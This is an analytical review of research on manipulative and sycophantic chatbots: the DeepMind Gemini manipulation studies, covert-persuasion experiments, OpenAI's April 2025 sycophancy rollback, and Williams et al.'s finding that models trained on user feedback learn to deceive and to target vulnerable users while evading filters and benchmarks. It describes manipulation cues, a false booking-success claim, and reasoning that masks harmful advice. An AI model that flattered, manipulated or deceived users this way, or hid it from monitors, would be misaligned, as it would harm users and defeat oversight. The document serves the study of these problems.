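The company behind a chatbot is best placed to disclose its aims, since it writes the system prompt and knows how the product makes money, but it may also have the most to lose from doing so. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who learned of the chatbot's aim supported stronger penalties against the campaign behind it. The researchers point out that such disclosure depends on what the company reports, and conclude that it should be binding and open to audit.

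An independent monitor would not share the company's incentives, but it would have to read every message. *AI Watchdog* cites a survey in which 82% of people considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and therefore calls for the monitor to run on the user's own device. The prototype instead sends conversations to a server. The model it uses was more accurate than the eight others considered.

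The monitor would also give whoever runs it power over users. People who trusted AI more complied more often and reported less manipulation, so anyone who collected this information could learn who is easiest to steer. The dog also changed people's choices without making them report more manipulation, and a dishonest shop could offer a dog that barked only at competitors' products. Under Klenk's criterion, a warning is not manipulative if its designers chose it to show users a reason for doubt. A company that tried a hundred warnings and kept whichever reduced compliance most would not meet this criterion. The researchers want independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot.

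Warnings also leave much of the work to the user. Klenk makes a similar complaint about defining manipulation as hidden influence, which he says shifts the burden onto its victims. Users with dismissible warnings received about 13 alerts while planning a holiday and preparing a presentation. Smith and colleagues largely accept this objection. They worry about creating a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they should leave. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not show how many would have left. Smith and colleagues want future interfaces to make leaving easier and chatbots to respond when users object, for instance by dropping the hidden aim or handing the conversation to a different system.

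The objection is strongest against DISARM as tested. Anyone who can read a chatbot's plan to use guilt can block the reply before the user sees it, so a company with that access should fix the product instead of adding a tag. The objection is weaker against an independent monitor, whose makers cannot change the chatbot. People who depend on a system someone else controls may be better off with an imperfect warning than with none, if it is right often enough to be worth reading. With users' consent, the monitor's makers could also pool the alerts and report recurring patterns to the company or a regulator, which would put some of the work back on the people who can change the chatbot.

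## Google DeepMind's studies of manipulative models

A developer can test and change a model before any user talks to it, and researchers at Google DeepMind took this approach. In 2024 they mapped the ways a model's output could manipulate people, and in 2026 they published tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on more than 10,000 participants. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how far people changed their minds, which makes it harder to control manipulation by looking for it in text.

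### From model features to psychological mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues call a model's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information.
- It is likely to undermine the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

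This definition does not require intent, so researchers can apply it to a model without making claims about its mind. It resembles the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. However, the third condition should exclude harmless shortcuts such as trusting a reliable source, though someone still has to judge when a shortcut makes a decision worse.

The 2024 paper then links features of a model to six psychological mechanisms and ranks the mechanisms by their risk of process harm.

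| Mechanism | Examples of contributing features | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, posing as a human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating, social pressure | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | A human name, saying "I", simulated emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, sycophancy, claims of shared interests | Intermediate |
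| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, anchoring, cherry-picked information | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views or personality | Lower |

Personalisation ranks lowest because tailoring an honest argument to the listener does not harm their reasoning. Someone who worries about their carbon footprint has good reason to want to hear that the train pollutes less. But knowing about a user can also make other mechanisms more effective, as when a chatbot uses fearmongering on someone prone to anxiety. El-Sayed and colleagues say the ranking is inexact and use it only to decide which mechanisms to tackle first.

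The map is useful to designers because it lists things they can change. For example, a team could remove simulated emotion from a companion app without first deciding whether each emotional message is manipulative.

### The proposed controls

The easiest control to apply is a prompt that tells the model to write neutrally or to avoid specific manipulative tactics. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend trying this but warn that prompts are fragile and that there is no principled reason to expect them to work reliably.

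A developer could also use a classifier to detect manipulative passages, by giving a general language model definitions and a few examples or by training a model on hundreds or thousands of labelled texts. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating online comments, had already trained classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation (setting one group against another). The developer could use such classifiers to filter out manipulative replies or to penalise the model for them during training.

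Human raters could also mark down manipulative answers. But raters may miss manipulation or even reward it, as with flattery, so El-Sayed and colleagues suggest giving them AI assistants that criticise each answer. Interpretability would avoid the problem in principle, because nobody would have to judge a persuasive text, but when their paper was written, attempts to detect lies this way had serious limitations.

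In the 2026 tests, Google DeepMind's researchers tried the classifier that relies on definitions and examples. They have also run the experiments with human participants that the 2024 paper called for. They do not seem to have published any attempt to reduce manipulation through human feedback or interpretability.

### DarkBench and its successors

Most earlier tests examined only what a model wrote. DarkBench (Kran et al., 2025), the source of AI Watchdog's five dark patterns, checks a model's replies for patterns such as sneaking, sycophancy and attempts to keep users talking. It looks at single replies, so it misses pressure that builds up over a conversation.

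No single test has replaced DarkBench, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes several that use longer exchanges. DeceptionBench also examines the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenDeception uses AI systems to play the users, and PersuSafety tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks and how outside pressure affects its behaviour.

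These tests are easy to repeat for every new model, but they cannot show whether manipulation changes people's minds. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore moved to experiments with people.

### Testing Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first gave their view of a question on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

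- **Cards:** participants read six short statements that favoured one side, without using AI.
- **Covert goal:** they talked to Gemini 3 Pro, whose hidden instructions told it to promote one side but not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- **Covert goal and tactics:** the hidden instructions also told the model to use specific manipulative cues.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. With help from outside experts, the researchers chose eight cues from the 2024 map to track: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

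The studies involved ordinary decisions. In the policy studies, people considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that can leave people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

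Participants could then act on their views by signing a petition and donating part of their bonus, staking a bonus on their investment strategy, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only afterwards. Because they believed their choices would cost or earn them real money, these tasks are more informative than asking them what they might do.

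### Results in finance, policy and health

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who began neutral or on the promoted side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint. The percentages below come from the study's published counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

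| | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finance:** belief strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| **Finance:** belief flipped | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| **Finance:** staked bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| **Policy:** belief strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| **Policy:** belief flipped | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| **Policy:** donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Health:** belief strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
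| **Health:** belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| **Health:** paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance. It changed beliefs less in policy, but it raised the share of people who signed a petition from 34% to about 40%. It had no detectable effect on donations.

In the health studies, however, the model strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did when it had only a covert goal. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants in the health studies found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable than participants in the other domains did. The cards were also unusually persuasive in health, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

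Persuasive cards cannot explain the gap between the two chatbot conditions, because both are compared with the same cards. In health, the model strengthened or flipped more beliefs when instructed to use tactics. In finance, the difference was smaller and appeared only for strengthened beliefs. In policy, the two chatbot conditions did not differ significantly on any measure.

A more serious limitation is that no participants talked to an honest version of Gemini. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the effects in finance may be large because a conversation can help people understand an investment better than six cards can. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it may include the effects of good arguments as well as manipulation. The finance results show that a one-sided chatbot influences people more than one-sided cards do, but not how much of that influence is manipulation.

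The results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to pay or commit themselves in the health and policy studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pool the chatbot and card conditions, so they may reflect general differences in how people respond to such studies rather than in how easily AI influences them. Either way, a company cannot assume that results from American users apply in India.

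### How often the model used manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues counted the cues by giving another language model definitions and examples, then having it judge every reply in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the instructions requested tactics and in 8.8% when they gave only a covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning an out-group and appeals to guilt.

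The 8.8% figure matters for design because the instructions did not ask for manipulation and forbade deception. In conversations the researchers generated between Gemini and a language model playing the participant, cues appeared in 22.3% of replies when Gemini had a covert goal and 1.9% when it was supposed to help the participant decide. Instructing a model to win someone over therefore seems enough to produce some guilt trips and scare tactics.

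The same simulations are a reason for caution about benchmarks that rely on simulated users. When the model was told to use manipulative tactics, the judge found manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, more than twice the rate with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently from real people.

The AI judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with lay human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of mostly borderline cases. Problems with the human labels may partly explain the low agreement, because experts who reviewed a small sample agreed slightly more with the judge than with the lay raters, though not much with either. False alarms probably do not explain the whole 8.8%, since the judge flagged few replies in the simulated conversations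 where Gemini was only helping. But the exact rates depend on how the judge classifies borderline cases.

In the policy studies, asking the model to use manipulative tactics more than tripled the share of replies containing manipulative cues but made no detectable difference to what people believed or did. People tended to move towards the model's position more when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings, and less when it appealed to fear or guilt.

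These associations do not show that guilt trips backfire. The model may have used guilt trips because people were already resisting. The researchers also tested many associations without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

### Hidden objectives without supplied tactics

An earlier experiment also found that giving a model tactics added little. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine practical or emotional problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

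One group talked to a neutral chatbot. A second group talked to a chatbot with a hidden objective. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third group's chatbot had the same objective and a list of established manipulation strategies.

In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral chatbot, 42.3% with the chatbot that had a hidden objective, and 41.5% with the one that was also given strategies. The pattern was similar for financial choices, where people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative chatbot. The published rates for the neutral chatbot in financial choices conflict (28.3% and 35.8%), but both are far below 60%.

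This experiment supports a stronger conclusion about harm than the Gemini studies do, because it included a neutral chatbot and options that were clearly bad for the user. However, the choices were hypothetical, so people had less reason to be careful.

Both manipulative chatbots in Sabour and colleagues' study received the participant's personality traits and were instructed to consider the person's vulnerabilities and select a strategy before each reply. The study's conclusion that a hidden objective is sufficient to cause harm is therefore a little too strong. The experiment shows that GPT-4o did not need a list of tactics, but not what it would have done with only a sales target. The covert-goal condition in the Gemini studies comes closer to testing that.

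The chatbot with the list of strategies relied mainly on pleasant tactics. It used "pleasure induction", making the user feel good, in 30% of its financial replies and 46% of its emotional ones, and guilt trips in only 2% and 5%. Most participants found both manipulative chatbots helpful. In the financial problems, 13% of participants volunteered a suspicion about the chatbot's motives when it had only the hidden objective, and 29% did when it also had the list. The list may have made manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

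### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In both experiments, people had to discuss the question on which the chatbot was meant to influence them. Everyday users choose their own topics, which gives a chatbot fewer opportunities to influence them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with 3,160 American voters who used a purpose-built assistant for their own tasks.

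After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly changed some participants' assistants. For the next eight weeks, these assistants argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

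The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the covert arguments, which moved them by 0.034. This corresponds to a change of roughly 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, compared with roughly 1 point for the covert arguments.

The covert assistant had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity only partly explains its weaker effect. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for people who did receive the arguments, still far below that of the open conversation. The covert passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation versus 212 in the open conversation.

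Timing probably widened the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the covert group had last encountered the subject days or weeks earlier. Those who had an opportunity to encounter it in the final 24 hours showed a larger effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, although they may have differed from the rest of the group in other ways.

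The covert assistant also had drawbacks for its operator. Its users were slightly more likely to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

This is good news about one kind of covert political campaign, but it does not contradict the Gemini results. A person who asks a chatbot where to invest has already raised the subject on which the chatbot may have a hidden goal. The political experiment also relied on a restrained instruction in the system prompt, and Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive.

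### What a cue classifier can and cannot catch

Like the weak correlations that Shen and colleagues found, these results suggest that counting cues does not measure influence. This gives a reason to doubt classifiers that is separate from Klenk's point about context. In the policy studies, a company that cut the cue rate from 30.3% to 8.8% would have removed most of the visible manipulation but left the change in beliefs almost the same.

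That reduction would still be worthwhile, because fewer guilt trips mean less process harm. Developers can also use a classifier to notice when something in the training or instructions has gone wrong.

Another problem is that the eight cues Google DeepMind counted are mostly unpleasant, and none covers flattery, charm or cherry-picked information, although the 2024 map includes flattery and cherry-picking. A chatbot that made users feel good and didn't mention a better option could therefore score zero. If a developer trained a model to lower this score, the model might learn to rely on tactics the classifier misses, much as a health assistant could learn to shame people without using forbidden words.

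Velez and colleagues used a language model as a classifier to make covert persuasion less conspicuous. The model checked whether each mention of basic income seemed natural or forced, and the software deleted forced closing paragraphs before the user saw them. A company with bad intentions could similarly use a classifier for manipulative cues to make its manipulation harder to notice.

Checks on a system's goals would address the problem more directly. In all three experiments the goal was in the system prompt, so an auditor with access to the prompt could have read it. Without that access, auditors could ask different versions of a chatbot the same questions and look for a consistent slant. Velez and colleagues propose this kind of outside audit, reasoning that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. The method resembles the counterfactual test Klenk suggests.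 Auditors would need a trustworthy version for comparison, and they would need to ask many questions because a slant may appear in only a few conversations out of a hundred.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind uses its manipulation tests mainly to look for extreme capabilities. The company has had a policy for severe risks from its most advanced models since May 2024, and Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to it in September of that year. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative said the company had developed new evaluations for this risk. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation among the four main risks the policy covers. The study by Akbulut and colleagues explains the methods behind the company's published manipulation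 results for Gemini 3 Pro.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and harm on a severe scale could reasonably result. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and does not attach a number to it.

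Before the first public release of a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each critical level. It sets an alert threshold below each level to leave some margin before the next assessment. If a model crosses that threshold, staff analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. The plan may add safeguards, or just move the threshold if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level. If a model reaches the critical level, the company needs to make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it.

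The policy assesses how much harm generative AI adds compared with a world without it, which may explain why the Gemini studies used cards as their baseline. That comparison helps show what a propagandist would gain from the model, but a product designer would learn more from a comparison with an honest chatbot.

The policy would also miss most of the manipulation that concerns designers. A health assistant that shames its users could affect many people without causing severe harm. Google DeepMind has added a lower level for significant but not severe harm from some other risks, including biological weapons, but not from manipulation. The policy also treats manipulation as misuse by a hostile person, which does not fit a model that learns manipulative habits in training. Other company policies may cover such cases, since the framework deals only with the gravest risks.

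Google DeepMind's staff decide whether a model has reached a level and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though they may consult outside experts. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises this reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. The published study partly answers this criticism by describing the testing methods in enough detail for other researchers to repeat them on Gemini or a competitor's model.

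## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and training on user approval

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI said this was unintended, and its written rules for its models already discouraged flattery. The case therefore tests whether designers control what a model learns.

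OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a brief post from 29 April, describes the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with details of the training and testing. It also describes behaviour worse than flattery, in which the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

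### What changed in training

OpenAI updates a model by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. During the reinforcement learning stage, training favours answers that score highly on a combination of reward signals. These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

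The April update added a reward signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither account reports a test that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

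### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI put the model through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful in use | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Included no measure of sycophancy that could affect the launch |
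| A/B test with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers did not name it as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The update had good scores, but a few experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI chose to release it because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

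The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because it counted the same kind of clicks that the new reward signal had trained the model to get. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved. The staff testers applied a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something that the test results did not show.

### Withdrawal and new procedures

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which was a quick way to reduce the damage. Removing what the model had learned required replacing it, so on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

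OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, block a release even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

These changes are sensible. The first is the most important because it allows a tester's doubts to outweigh a popular result, but outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI has kept to it. The company has shown that it will withdraw other models quickly. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in June 2025 it rolled back an update to o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after release. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring found that more answers were triggering content flags.

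In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This planned change is more doubtful. It should help with flattery that people later regret, but someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years, so a long-term measure could reward dependence.

### From approval to manipulation

Training on approval can produce manipulation even if everyone involved wants the model to be honest. It might happen like this:

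1. The model writes many answers to similar questions, and by chance some are more flattering or leave out more bad news than others.
2. Some users prefer those answers. They may enjoy being told they are right, or they may not yet know that the advice was bad.
3. Training makes similar answers more likely. The clicks show that users were pleased, but not whether the answers helped them.
4. Users rate the new model's answers, which are already a little more flattering, and the process repeats.
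5. If conversations contain clues about who responds well to flattery, the model can learn to flatter those people and treat everyone else normally.

The last step can increase approval even if few users respond this way. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users click thumbs-up only when a chatbot encourages a bad habit, and the other 980 only when it discourages one. A model that always discourages the habit gets 980 thumbs-up, one that always encourages it gets 20, and one that can tell the two groups apart can get all 1,000.

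Flattery is not always manipulation, and philosophers would disagree about whether the April update was manipulative. It does not meet a definition that requires an intention to trick, because apparently nobody intended to trick users. It fits the indifference criterion much better, at least where the model flattered users because flattery had earned approval in training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to look preferable to human evaluators without actually improving the answers.

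### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this process several months before the ChatGPT incident. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations. These began from about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

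| Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs | To encourage the user and stop mentioning the consequences |
| A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | To claim that it succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, which made the user more likely to do it |
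| A user's political question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, all the simulated users rewarded it with their ratings, which is unrealistic for the therapy chats, where many real people would value a hard truth. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy chats with a mixed population. Most users were independent and rewarded good advice, while the rest were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement.

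Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This also happened when the two groups differed in other ways and no one was described as gullible.

This kind of targeting would have been much harder for OpenAI to catch. The April update affected enough people for the company to recognise the problem within days. A model that misbehaved with only 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 500 million at the time, would still have affected 10 million people. But the average result of an A/B test might barely have changed, and staff testers might not have resembled the users it targeted.

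Training on ratings from paid raters carries less of this risk. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users rate answers themselves, their messages reveal a lot about them, and a memory of past conversations reveals more. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

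### Fixes that partly failed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests, so a developer might have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

In the second, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one that gave GPT-4o-mini written principles. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to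 detect because a friend might ask the same question.

The filter failed for two reasons. In the booking and advice tasks, it often missed subtle manipulation. In the therapy and political tasks, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but borderline ones still passed, and these small steps in a harmful direction were apparently enough for the model to learn from.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed much of the problem, as many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users in the therapy chats were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores, presumably because the test questions contained none of the clues that triggered the bad advice.

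Reading the model's reasoning would not have helped much either. When the researchers asked one of the trained models to write down its thoughts before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect what produces the answer, but a reviewer checking it for malicious intentions would usually have found good intentions instead. This is another reason to prefer a definition of manipulation that does not require bad intentions.

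The experiment shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They admit that the advice task was unrealistic because the simulated users always had a good experience after the harmful action. They also trained on ratings alone, whereas OpenAI combined ratings with other signals. A stronger main signal might prevent the worst results, though OpenAI's was not strong enough in April 2025.

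### How real people respond to flattery

Real users can reward flattery without being gullible. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first compared 11 language models with people who had answered similar requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than the people did, including in cases that involved deceiving or harming someone.

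The researchers then ran experiments in which people considered conflicts with others. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

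These experiments supply much of the evidence that the simulations lack. If ordinary people prefer answers that make them less willing to repair a relationship, they will reward those answers with higher ratings. The other person in the conflict is an indirect stakeholder, affected by the answers but unable to rate them. The experiments measured what people intended to do shortly after reading a chatbot's answers or talking to it, so they do not show how many would have apologised.

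### Two sets of written rules

Companies also try to prevent such behaviour by writing down how a model should act. OpenAI published the first version of its rules, the Model Spec, in 2024. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026, which has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

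In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparable document for its Claude models, called a constitution. The two companies address similar topics in different ways.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation | Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses |
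| **Flattery** | The model should avoid sycophancy by default, including white lies that work against the user's interests | Claude should not flatter people or be sycophantic |
| **Dependence** | The model should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on it | Claude should not encourage reliance that is against a person's interests, but may accept reliance they would endorse on reflection |

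The Model Spec's entry on manipulation is one of OpenAI's "red lines", which are commitments by the company. The October 2025 version states this red line without defining manipulation (OpenAI, 2025), and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reports that the red lines have not changed (Mowshowitz, 2026). The wording mainly concerns people who misuse a model, so it fits a propaganda campaign better than a model that has learned bad behavior from user feedback.

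Another passage of the current Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, fits the April incident better. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. This comes close to Tarsney's test of what people would choose with enough information and time. But OpenAI does not let the model act on its guess about that choice. For example, the model may suggest that a user will regret sending an angry email, but it must leave the decision to the user.

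The constitution's view of manipulation is closest to the definition of it as bypassing reason, since Anthropic tells Claude not to bypass people's rational agency. It avoids the main weakness of that definition by allowing emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, so Claude could alarm someone who is about to eat a dangerous meal. That exception resembles Klenk's idea of revealing reasons. Anthropic also borrows from the idea of hidden influence by treating Claude's discomfort with disclosing how it is influencing someone as a warning sign.

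The difference could matter for the health assistant that tells a user to be ashamed of her meal. Under the constitution, the message is probably unacceptable whatever its results, because it exploits a weakness and gives her no relevant information. OpenAI's passage about reflection, like Tarsney's test, could allow the message if she welcomed the result, although the values of care and human agency might still count against it.

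The rules also differ in who can change them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the October revision, lists avoiding sycophancy as a default that users and developers can adjust within safety limits. This lets a user ask for uncritical encouragement, but a developer might want flattery for commercial reasons. When OpenAI introduced the rule against encouraging isolation and emotional reliance in October 2025, it gave the rule the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers could override it. Anthropic similarly forbids companies that build products on Claude from using it to manipulate users against their own interests.

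More broadly, Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so do not show a model what to do in hard cases. For flattery, the hard cases are the important ones, such as deciding how warmly to respond to a beginner's mediocre poem. Ruling out praise for a dangerous plan is much easier.

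### How rules enter training

A written rule affects a model only if the model is trained to follow it. OpenAI scores answers partly by whether they follow the Model Spec, and weighs that score against others, including whether users like the answer. In April 2025 the Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, as OpenAI acknowledges, but training on the combined scores still made the model sycophantic.

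OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. Anthropic uses Claude to write training conversations based on the constitution and to rank possible answers by how well they fit it. Both methods teach the rules more directly than training on users' clicks can. But they also depend on a model's judgement of what counts as flattery or manipulation, and the filters that Williams and colleagues tried had trouble making that judgement.

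OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind a new rule, may accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. The targeted model in the 2% experiment shows how such failures could go unnoticed, because it gave most users exactly the advice its developers would have wanted.

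Written rules are still useful because they let outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a decision. Without the Spec, OpenAI could have described the April model as having a friendlier personality, and critics would have had no published standard to hold the company to.

### Results since the incident

OpenAI began to report measurements of sycophancy after the incident. It published a safety document, called a system card, with GPT-5 in August 2025. On the card's test of sycophantic answers, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These are large improvements, though OpenAI designed the test and defined what counted as sycophancy.

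*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a later test covering the whole Model Spec, with 596 short conversations that check 225 of its provisions. For each conversation, a researcher approved a note explaining what the provision requires, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the model's answer against that note. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, in 87%.

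In design-for-values terms, this is a serious attempt to turn values into requirements that a tester can check. But it averages fewer than three conversations per provision, and the overall score does not measure how much models flatter people. Guo and Wolfe describe it as a low-resolution view and note that some of the improvement is expected, because the Spec changed after OpenAI had trained the older models. The grader also gave itself the highest score. Because the conversations are simple and short, the evaluation would probably miss both pressure that builds slowly and behaviour aimed at a few vulnerable users.

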